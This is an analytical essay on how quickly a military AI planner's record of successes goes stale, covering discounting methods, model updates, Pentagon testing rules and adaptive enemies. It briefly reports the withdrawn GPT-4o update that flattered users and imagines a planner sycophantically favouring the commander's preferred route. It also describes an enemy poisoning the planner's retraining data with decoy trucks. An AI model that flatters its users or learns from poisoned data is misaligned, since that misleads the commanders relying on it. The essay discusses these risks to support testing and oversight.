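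The timing of the failures also matters. If both came in the first two months, the 3-month half-life gives 85 percent in month 20. If they came in the last two, it gives 59 percent. With a 24-month half-life, these cases give 88 and 83 percent, so a long half-life would make it harder to see that a planner had just started to fail.

The 55 percent estimate reflects how little the commander knows about how the planner would do now. Without recent evidence, the formula has moved most of the way back to its starting point of 50 percent, which doesn't mean that the planner has become worse. If other planners in similar wars had succeeded 70 percent of the time, 70 would be a better starting point, and the estimate should drift toward that instead.

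Discounting old results also doesn't account for an enemy who is trying to defeat the method. While jamming was ruining the Excalibur shells in 2023, a gunner who only discounted the January results would have lowered the estimate slightly, from 55 percent toward 50, and would have got close to the real 6 percent only by firing and missing. If a commander has reason to think that the enemy has found a countermeasure, the estimate should go below the 50 percent starting point.

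### How soccer forecasters choose a half-life

Soccer forecasters choose half-lives by testing them against match results. Ley and colleagues used 3,300 Premier League matches to test ten statistical models with every half-life from 30 days to two years, in steps of 30 days. For each model, they kept the half-life whose forecasts came closest to the actual results, which was 390 days for the best model. When they used 4,268 matches between national teams from around the world, the best model's half-life was three years.

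Other forecasters use similar figures. *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the FIFA Women's World Cup 2019* (2019) found 500 days for women's national teams by the same kind of search. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) still uses a rate equivalent to about a year, which Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles fitted to club matches in 1997.

The best half-life for forecasting balances stale evidence against too little evidence, so it will tend to be longer where results are rare. A club plays 38 league matches a season, so a forecaster can ignore last year's matches and still have plenty of data. National teams play much less often, and a short half-life would leave almost no data. Their longer half-life therefore doesn't show that they change three times as slowly as clubs. Strategists' results are very rare, which is an argument for counting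 a general's old campaigns for longer than the pace of change alone would suggest.

The old FIFA world ranking shows the problems with a cruder rule. It counted matches in yearly blocks, so a match lost about half its value on the day it turned a year old. Scotland went from 50th to 63rd to 35th between August and October 2013. The ranking also gave little credit for friendly games, and Poland avoided them in the year before the 2018 World Cup draw. Poland was ranked sixth and became a top seed, though Ley and colleagues' method put it 15th. It finished last in its group. FIFA has since replaced the ranking. A military contractor whose software is judged by a discounted score would have the same reason to avoid hard tests that count for little.

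### A ceiling on how much evidence can build up

Discounting has a consequence that is easy to overlook. If results arrive at regular intervals of length d, the record can never be worth more than

1 / (1 − (1/2)^(d/H))

fresh results, however long it gets. For monthly operations and a 3-month half-life the ceiling is 4.85. The planner reached 4.80 in its first twenty months, so another twenty years of the same work would add 0.05. Even a planner that never failed could not get an estimate above 85 percent, starting from the uniform prior.

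For generals the ceiling is much lower. Suppose a general fights one campaign every ten years and the half-life is two years. Ten years is five half-lives, so the previous campaign counts for 1/32, the one before that for 1/1024, and so on. The total never exceeds 32/31, or about 1.03 fresh campaigns. A general who had won every campaign of a long career would have an estimate of 67 percent just after the latest victory and 51 percent just before the next war.

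That last figure looks absurd, perhaps because two years is too short a half-life for a general. But the ceiling stays low unless the half-life is very long. It is 2 campaigns with a half-life of 10 years and 3.4 with a half-life of 20 years.

The ceiling rises when results come more often. With a 3-month half-life, it would be about 19 fresh results if the army ran an operation every week instead of every month. A record can therefore be strong in tactics but almost empty in strategy, which gets only one result per war. Waiting for more wars doesn't help, because the old ones lose value as fast as new ones arrive.

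### Glicko: keep the rating, widen the doubt

Chess organizers have to rate players who return after a year away. The statistician Mark Glickman invented the Glicko system for this in the 1990s. It gives each player a rating and a ratings deviation, or RD, which measures how uncertain the rating is. The player's true strength is about 95 percent likely to lie within 1.96 RDs of the rating.

Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, gives the original rule for a month without games. The system squares the RD, adds a constant c², takes the square root, and never lets the result go above 350, the RD of a player about whom it knows nothing. After t months this becomes

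RD' = min(√(RD² + c²t), 350)

Uncertainty about the player's skill grows with the square root of time here, because each month may have made the player a little better or a little worse. The insurgents' lead in Johnson and colleagues' coin-toss model grows in the same way.

A common way to set c is to decide how long a typical player would have to go without playing for their RD to rise from 50 to 350, the value for a complete unknown. If the answer is 100 months, c² is (350² − 50²)/100, or 1,200. A player rated 1500 with an RD of 50 probably has a true rating between 1402 and 1598. After a year away, the RD is √(50² + 12 × 1,200), or 130, and the range widens to between 1245 and 1755.

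Under Glicko, a chess player rated 1500 keeps that rating through a long absence, but the next few games count for more. The help page *How do ratings work on Chess.com* explains that the site can't tell whether someone who stopped playing has been practicing elsewhere or hasn't played at all. After ten years of peace, the current ability of an army and its rivals is similarly uncertain.

For a strategist, Glicko seems more sensible than the uniform prior in one way, since nobody would think a great general had become average just because the war stopped. But like the uniform prior, it doesn't account for enemies who adapt. It treats improvement and decline as equally likely, which is reasonable for a chess player taking a break but overrates a planner whose opponent spent the quiet year studying the last twenty operations.

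In chess, c can be measured. Glickman fitted the settings of a later version of his rating system to more than ten years of real games, which gives a c of about 18 a month. With that value, the player's RD would rise from 50 to only about 81 in a year, instead of 130. Chess ratings apparently go out of date more slowly than the rule of thumb implies, and finding this out took a very large collection of games.

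### Sudden breaks

Half-lives and Glicko both discount evidence gradually, but in war evidence often goes out of date abruptly. A tactic can work for months, then stop working within weeks after the enemy gets cable-guided drones. Statisticians call the moment of such a shift a change point.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, divide a series of results into runs within which conditions stay the same. After a change point, the new conditions are unrelated to the old ones, so results from before the change no longer count at all. The program has no record of when changes occur, so after each new result it calculates the probability that the current run began one month ago, two months ago and so on. Its forecast averages over these possibilities, weighting each by its probability. When Adams and MacKay tested the program on measurements from drilling a well,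 its estimate of the run length dropped to zero where the readings jumped.

In the simplest version, the chance of a break is the same every month. If it is 10 percent, the chance of no break in a year is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or 28 percent. After the quiet year there is a 28 percent chance that the planner's record still applies in full and a 72 percent chance that it is worthless. Weighting 86 percent for the first case and 50 percent for the second by these chances gives an overall estimate of 60 percent.

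On average this is the same as a half-life of 6.6 months, because 0.9^6.6 is about 0.5. A commander using a half-life should trust the record a bit less each month, but one using a change-point model should mostly try to find out whether the change has happened, which a few new results can settle.

Suppose there was no quiet year and nothing changed in the first 20 months. Before month 21, the chance that something has just changed is 10 percent. If the operation fails, the chance rises to 29 percent, because failure is more likely after a change (50 percent) than before one (14 percent). A second failure in a row raises it to 67 percent, and a third to 89 percent.

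The change-point model gives a higher estimate than the 3-month half-life method when the record is steady, but its estimate falls faster after failures. In month 20 it gives the next plan an 83 percent chance of success, compared with 78 percent for the half-life method. After two failures, it gives 45 percent, compared with 55 percent.

The 10 percent monthly chance is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. McCue's figure for the Bay of Biscay, one important change about every five months, would mean a 20 percent chance each month, leaving the record only a 7 percent chance of surviving a year. If the monthly chance were 2 percent, the record would have a 78 percent chance of surviving a year.

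It is also unrealistic to assume a constant chance of a break, because a string of successes provokes an enemy to change. Adams and MacKay's method lets the chance depend on how long the run has lasted, but an army would need to know how the two are related. Some breaks can be identified without statistics. SpaceX cut off the Russian drones' Starlink terminals on a known date, so a Russian planner could stop counting the earlier flights.

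In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Glickman (2000) adds a third number to his earlier system, the player's volatility, which rises when results become erratic. Higher volatility increases the player's rating deviation (RD), so new games change the old rating more quickly.

### Measured decay when rivals learn the trick

All these methods require an estimate of how fast the evidence ages. Researchers have measured this in the stock market, where informed rivals compete away a known advantage.

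Economists often report a characteristic of companies that seems to predict which stocks will do well, such as a recent rise in price. An investor can test it by buying the top-scoring fifth of stocks and betting against the bottom fifth. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, did this for 97 predictors from 80 studies and split each predictor's record into three periods: the years the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication (nearly five years on average), and the years after publication.

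The split separates two reasons a good record might not last. If researchers only found lucky patterns in old data, returns should drop as soon as the data end, and publication should make no further difference. If other investors read the study and copy its strategy, returns should drop again after publication.

The average predictor of stock returns earned 0.58 percent a month over the period covered by the original study's data. Returns were 26 percent lower between the end of that period and the study's publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference, about 32 percentage points, to investors trading on what they had read. They think this is a minimum, since some investors will have seen drafts before publication.

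Other evidence in the study fits this explanation. The predictors with the highest original returns fell the most, as Luttwak would expect of a weapon that does a lot of damage. Returns held up better where the stocks were risky or hard to trade, which made copying expensive. After publication, investors traded the stocks in question more and bet more against the low-scoring ones.

The decline doesn't follow a half-life, though. In the first two years after publication, returns were a little over 0.2 percentage points a month below the original level. They were about 0.4 points below in the third and fourth years, 0.2 in the fifth, and 0.34 from then on. McLean and Pontiff warn that the yearly figures are rough. But with a half-life, returns would have kept falling toward zero, while the average predictor settled at around 40 percent of its original return, as one would expect if rivals stop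 copying once it no longer covers its cost. Wartime advantages may often behave the same way, and a commander who assumed that they fade to nothing would retire some useful methods.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, cast doubt on how much publication explains the fall in a predictor's returns. They had a computer build 29,000 ratios from company accounts and select, without using any theory, those that would have predicted returns in the past. After the original sample periods, these ratios kept 51 percent of their returns, and published predictors kept 53 percent. Most of the computer's ratios had never been published, so journal readers can't be the whole explanation. However, the ratios often reflected the same themes as the economists' predictors, such as companies that invest heavily, so investors could have been competing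 those returns away too. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) also warns that falling returns alone don't show that rivals have crowded in.

Old predictors of stock returns have done worse in more recent data. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, found that the median return of about 200 predictors fell from 0.48 percent a month up to 2005 to 0.19 percent afterward. Without the smallest companies, the later figure was 0.07 percent, too little to cover trading costs. Chen and Welch attribute the decline to cheaper and faster trading as well as publication. AI strategies seem to weaken too. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) followed a trading strategy based on TimesFM, a forecasting model, and found that its edge shrank steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. The decline didn't visibly change when the model and its successor became public, so the edge seems to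 have faded gradually rather than suddenly.

A strategy's decay is much easier to measure in markets than in war, because prices are published every day, researchers can recalculate any strategy's past returns, and nobody hides the results. Investors also weaken a strategy only as a side effect of copying it, while an enemy is trying to make its opponent's strategy fail.

The 26 percent fall before publication has a parallel in choosing strategists. Economists publish the patterns that look best, and some of those look best partly through luck, so the fall has little to do with aging. Suppose an army tries out ten planners, each with a true success rate of 80 percent, for twenty operations each. The chance that at least one of them gets 18 or more successes is about 90 percent. If the army then picks that planner, the planner's results will probably drop in later operations, even if the enemy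 hasn't changed. Discounting old results with a half-life won't correct for this, because the correction depends on how many planners the army tried.

### What half-life should a strategist get?

Nobody seems to have measured a half-life for strategic skill. In principle, a researcher could use the soccer method by collecting the results of many commanders, trying different half-lives, and keeping the one that best predicted each commander's next result. But Ley and colleagues had thousands of matches under the same rules, whereas few commanders fight more than a handful of campaigns, against different enemies and with different armies. The half-life can't be estimated from the planner's own record either, because with only two failures in twenty, almost any half-life fits about equally well.

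Bendett's range for Ukraine, one cycle every two weeks to three months, gives a rough idea of the half-life. If each cycle made half of what the planner relies on obsolete, the half-life would be one cycle. With a two-week cycle, the twenty results would then be worth 1.3 fresh ones. But most changes affect only part of what a planner does. If each cycle made a tenth of it obsolete, the half-life would be 6.6 cycles, or 3 to 20 months. That span includes almost all the half-lives over which the table's answers after a quiet year go from poor to good.

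The commander may still be able to decide without knowing the exact half-life. Suppose they would follow the planner after the quiet year only if the estimate were at least 75 percent. The estimate reaches that level at a half-life of about 8 months, so the commander only needs to know whether the half-life is longer or shorter than that. To judge this, they could ask what the enemy has changed in the past 8 months and how many of the old plans would still have worked.

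A half-life that is too short can also do harm, as it did when the squadrons switched off their radar over the Bay of Biscay. An army that discounts its planner's record to 55 percent should compare that figure with how well its human staff would do after the same quiet year, since the staff's record has aged too.

The record probably needs more than one half-life, because skill at supply lasts much longer than knowledge of an enemy's habits. The army could give its knowledge of truck routes a half-life of 3 months and its supply calculations one of 5 years. After the quiet year, the same twenty operations would then count as 0.3 fresh results about where the trucks go and 15.6 about how much fuel a strike force needs. The officer who marks each operation would have to write down which part of the plan worked or failed, because a single mark of "success" or "failure" can't be divided up afterward.

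## Can updating the AI keep its record current?

The army could retrain its AI planner on the latest operations or replace it with a newer model, and the enemy's tricks might then stop working against it. But the old version achieved the 18 successes in 20, and changing the strategist makes a record go out of date, as a change in the opponent does.

If the army freezes the planner, the record still describes the software in use, but the enemy moves further away from the conditions in which that record was made. Neither freezing nor updating the planner gives the commander a record that is both long and current. If the army updates the planner every three months, for example, the version in use will never have more than three results of its own, and even three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 percent.

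### What an update can change

Updates can have unintended effects. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. An AI planner that changed in the same way might start proposing whichever road the commander already seemed to favor, and a test of its knowledge of roads, weapons and fuel wouldn't reveal the change.

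In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84 percent of the time and the June version 51 percent, about as good as guessing. Accuracy fell partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. A headquarters that had spent a year learning how to word its requests could lose the benefit the day the model was updated.

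Replacing one company's model with another's can matter just as much. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote programs that play a maritime version of capture the flag with three players a side. Under OpenEvolve, an existing system for improving such programs, the finished programs won 50 percent of their test games when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the code and 36 percent when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Under the paper's own system, the figures were 68 and 65 percent. The effect of changing models depended on the system used, and could only be found by playing the games.

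The army can keep part of the old record by replaying the twenty months, giving the new version the intelligence from each one and comparing its plans with the old ones. Suppose 15 of the 20 plans are essentially the same, and 14 of those 15 succeeded. Those results are still evidence about the new version. In the other five months, the new version would have done something that nobody has tried. Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so the army should also run the old version twice to see how often its own plans match. The replay can't detect a change in the enemy because it uses old intelligence.

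### How soon a newer model overtakes a version

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, but that figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, so the doubling time can't be calculated from these two figures.

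At this pace, time horizons double every 3.6 months, so they grow by a factor of about 1.2 in one month, 3.2 in six months and 10 in a year. An army that spent six months testing each new model before using it would always be using a model with about a third of the newest model's time horizon.

METR's tasks are largely software, and finishing a 27-hour programming job is weak evidence that a model can predict where an enemy will hide its trucks. So the doubling time measures how quickly better software becomes available, and the planner's judgment may go out of date more slowly. But the enemy can rent new models too, so a planner that isn't updated could fall behind even if the enemy never studied it.

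### What US rules require after a change

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires tests to give confidence that these weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures."

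Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. An approval can therefore go out of date for much the same reasons as a general's record, including changes in the strategist, the opponent and the technology.

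After a weapon's first operational tests, its developers must test any further change, even a small one, to make sure it hasn't degraded critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. Before the weapon is fielded, officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behavior.

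The monitoring and re-testing rules are mostly about safety. They are meant to ensure that the weapon still avoids unintended targets and resists tampering, so a weapon could meet them even after the enemy had learned to dodge it.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so a planner that only proposes operations probably falls outside it. The boundary is debatable because a semi-autonomous weapon may include software that identifies and ranks targets for an operator. Such weapons are exempt from the senior review but still need the testing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system.

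According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive was last updated in January 2023. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed schedule. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The 90 days ended on September 3, so a new version may have changed some of these requirements.

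### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon is also under orders to update its AI much faster. In the January AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, Hegseth told its AI office to arrange with suppliers for users to get the latest models within 30 days of public release. He wrote that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old." He listed testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, and set up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

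The 30-day target covers AI models in general and the directive covers weapons, so they mostly don't conflict. They do conflict when a new model goes into an autonomous weapon, since that could easily count as a substantial change of algorithm. The directive is department policy, not law, so the board could perhaps waive parts of it. The deputy secretary can already waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 30-day target would fully apply to an AI planner that only gives advice, but the directive's re-testing rules probably wouldn't. The strategy includes a project to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution," so this case will soon matter.

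Thirty days might be enough if the testers and tests were ready, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that they are not. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The most recent public accuracy figures for Maven, the military's best-known AI system, date from 2024 and describe earlier versions. Maven then identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Nobody outside the program can tell whether the software that helped choose targets in Iran was more or less accurate.

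Slow testing does not solve the problem either. Kane and Chaudhry report that a security authorization for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. At the pace METR reports, the newest models would by then have time horizons 10 to 32 times as long as the newly authorized model's. Kane and Chaudhry propose giving provisional security approval to models that change often, while keeping a separate check of whether the software does its job. Independent laboratories would repeat that check for every new version, comparing the version's accuracy with that of human analysts.

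### Judging a strategist by how quickly it adapts

If every version has a short record, the commander could give less weight to how often the planner has won and more to how quickly it recovers after the enemy changes. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) similarly argues that Western buyers of military AI favor accuracy and reliability when they should also measure how long a system takes to adapt to countermeasures. His main example is the Lancet, a Russian attack drone whose makers respond within weeks when operators find a weakness.

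A hypothetical comparison shows when this matters. Planner A succeeds 90 percent of the time in settled conditions, but only 20 percent of the time for three months after the enemy changes its methods. Planner B succeeds 80 percent of the time in settled conditions and also drops to 20 percent after a change, but recovers in one month. If the enemy changes its methods every n months, the average success rate is 90 − 210/n percent for A and 80 − 60/n percent for B.

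| Enemy changes every | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 48% | 68% |
| 15 months | 76% | 76% |
| 24 months | 81% | 78% |

The slower learner has a better record in settled conditions and does slightly better in a slow war, but it does much worse when an important change comes about every five months, the pace McCue estimated for the Bay of Biscay.

Enough evidence about recovery is hard to get. If the enemy changes its methods every five months, twenty months of operations include only about four chances to see the planner adapt. A supplier can also look quick by shipping an update every week, whether or not the updates help. Evaluators should therefore measure recovery time from the enemy's change to the month in which the success rate recovers. Ruzic's evidence on the Lancet drone doesn't establish this, because the 77.7 percent hit rate is a Russian claim and a series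 of upgrades doesn't show how soon each one solved its problem.

### Fit instead of reliability

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), who directs research at the US Army War College, doubts that past accuracy is the right test of an AI planner. Pfaff accepts that test for software that identifies vehicles, because people can check whether a vehicle really was a tank and retrain the software if it wasn't. Nobody can check a plan in the same way, because a plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the planner's reasoning.

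He wants commanders and staffs to ask in every decision cycle whether the people and software together fit the conditions they are working in. Representational fit is about whether the system detects and presents what matters, such as whether the planner's reports show that the trucks now move at night. Inferential fit concerns the explanations it produces, such as whether it attributes an empty road to night convoys or to an enemy running out of trucks. Adaptive fit is about feedback, so the staff would check whether the failure in month 21 changed the plan for month 22. If any of these got worse over several cycles, the planner would be drifting away from the conditions of the war.

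This could give earlier warning than a count of wins, because a staff might notice errors in the planner's picture of the situation before a plan fails. Pfaff also cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, since people stop checking it. Officers are likely to stop checking a planner that has succeeded 18 times out of 20.

But Pfaff's article offers no way to score fit, and no evidence that staffs who judge a system a good fit get better results. The staff would also be grading an arrangement it is part of. Inferential fit is probably the easiest kind to overrate, because language models write plausible explanations whether or not their plans are sound. Fit seems more useful as a reason to look closer than as a replacement for the track record.

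### Testing against opponents that improve too

In the capture-the-flag experiment, Li and colleagues tried a way of updating an AI that makes its record more informative. A language model rewrote playing programs over 400 rounds, starting from four handwritten ones, and the system kept the rewrites that did best in test games. Such systems usually test programs against a fixed set of opponents, which becomes a poor guide as the programs learn to beat them. Li and colleagues added each new champion to the set, so later programs had to beat that champion too. They also doubled the weight of whichever opponent the champion struggled with most.

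At the end, the programs played 20 games against each of ten opponents. Five came from the original test set, and the programs had never met the other five. These are the results with DeepSeek's model, averaged over three runs:

| System | Wins against familiar opponents | Wins against new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, growing set of opponents | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve, fixed set | 78% | 34% |
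| OpenEvolve, fixed set | 69% | 31% |

A buyer who looked only at results against familiar opponents would have chosen ShinkaEvolve.

The experiment covers a single game, and the researchers' system used more computing than its rivals. The growing set of opponents may not explain most of the system's success. When Li and colleagues removed it and kept everything else, the overall score fell from 0.521 to 0.450, but this was a single run, so chance could explain the gap. Removing the longer tests lowered the score more, to 0.385. Rankings based on three games per opponent barely correlated with rankings based on 20 to 40 games (0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A commander with three results for each new version of a planner may be no better informed.

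The five new opponents were also fixed programs that nobody had trained to beat the champion. The results are therefore good evidence of transfer within this game, but hardly any evidence of whether an opponent trained to beat the champion could do so. Go programs that trained against attackers learned to beat those attackers but still lost to new ones.

### An AI in the role of the enemy

A real enemy won't take part in tests, but an AI could play its role. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defense attachés and other officers from twelve NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. In the game's scenario, the crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, escorted by naval ships, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, in the Arctic.

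The AI was good at applying pressure without starting a war. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. Its moves divided the NATO players over whether to keep pushing or show restraint.

Four experts on Russia reviewed the game, and they and the attachés found the AI too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or overreacted, and it kept raising pressure in measured steps whatever NATO did. The Russia it played had no supply problems or confused orders. It also got some facts wrong, such as gas export terms for Poland, which doesn't buy liquefied gas from Russia.

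This is a serious problem for testing whether a planner can adapt, because such a test needs an opponent that changes its behavior. A planner could build a good record against this version of Russia by learning one pattern. Wolfe attributes much of the predictability to the game's instructions, which raised a Russian ministry's influence by only 0.1 after a NATO action, and recommends much larger shifts after events such as a humiliation. ChatGPT 4.0 was also far behind the best models by the time the report came out in June 2026, so newer models may not share its weaknesses as an opponent. The reviewers judged only how plausible the AI was, and no human team played the same Russia for comparison.

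### Does the ability to adapt carry over?

Judging strategists by how well they adapt works only if a strategist who adapted to one change will adapt to the next. Ryan, a retired Australian general, gives a discouraging example in his speech *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*. The US Army adapted to the threat of a Soviet attack in central Europe and used the resulting tactics successfully against Iraq in 1991. But after taking Baghdad in 2003, it was slow to see that it was fighting a different kind of war. The successful computer firms that Barnett and Pontikes studied had similar trouble when they changed direction.

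Ruzic calls Ukraine's military AI system the most rapidly adapting in the world, and he doesn't think a country at peace can copy it. The system relies on donations that pay for equipment within days, developers who work beside the troops, and a public that accepts unusual risks because the country's survival is at stake. He thinks other armies can borrow parts of it, such as placing engineers with combat units. If he is right about peacetime, Ukraine might also adapt more slowly some years after the war.

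An AI planner's ability to adapt depends mostly on the people who update it. The capture-the-flag champions were rewritten before their final matches by a system that used a simulator, a supply of opponents and more than 30,000 calls to a language model, and they learned nothing during the matches themselves. If the army changes supplier, or loses the engineers who collect its battle reports, the planner's past quick recoveries are no longer evidence of how well it will recover next time.

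The enemy can also attack the updating process. Ryan proposes doing this to opponents and calls it counteradaptation, which includes deceiving them about their surroundings and corrupting the lessons they collect. In the example, the enemy could run empty trucks along one road for two months, wait until the army had retrained the planner on reports of them, and then move the real supplies elsewhere. More frequent retraining gives the enemy more chances to mislead the planner.

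A fair test would simulate several kinds of change, such as night convoys, cable-guided drones and the loss of a satellite service. It would measure how long the AI takes to recover from each and check whether quick recovery from some predicts quick recovery from the rest. No one seems to have published such a test for a military planner.

### Signs that a record has expired

Some of the events that make a record stale are visible before the losses begin. They call for different kinds of fresh evidence.

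| Sign | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates, replaces or compresses the model | Both versions' plans for past months, then trial operations with the new version |
| The enemy has equipment that it lacked when the record began | Trials against captured or copied equipment |
| Operations succeed but the planner's forecasts are off, for example 15 trucks where it expected 40 | A monthly comparison of forecasts and results, and new reconnaissance |
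| The enemy avoids the kind of battle that the record covers | Results from the kinds of battle that still happen, or from exercises if there are none |
| Officers approve almost every plan unchanged | Deliberately flawed plans mixed in with the real ones, to see whether officers catch them |
| The enemy may have a copy of the model | An attacker that a friendly team trains against the same model |
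| Months pass without an operation | An exercise against human opponents who may do whatever they like |
| An outside company withdraws a service that the plans relied on | An exercise without that service |

The third row is probably the most useful, because forecasts can go wrong while the planner is still winning, and each operation yields several of them. A plan for one strike might predict the number of trucks, their arrival time, the air defenses and the fuel needed, which gives four results to check instead of a single success or failure.

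A few trial operations can be enough to catch a collapse in a planner's success rate. Suppose the commander runs five and decides in advance to stop trusting the record if two or more fail. A planner that still succeeds 90 percent of the time would fail this test about 8 percent of the time, and one that had dropped to 50 percent would fail it about 81 percent of the time. If the commander ran ten trials and set the threshold at three or more failures, those rates would be about 7 percent and 95 percent.

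At one operation a month, though, five trials take five months, and the enemy may well have changed again by then. The commander would need to run them within a few weeks, which probably means choosing minor targets. An enemy saving a trick for a major offensive would let those strikes succeed, so at least some of the trials should be exercises in which the opposing team has studied the planner's past operations and has a strong incentive to beat it.
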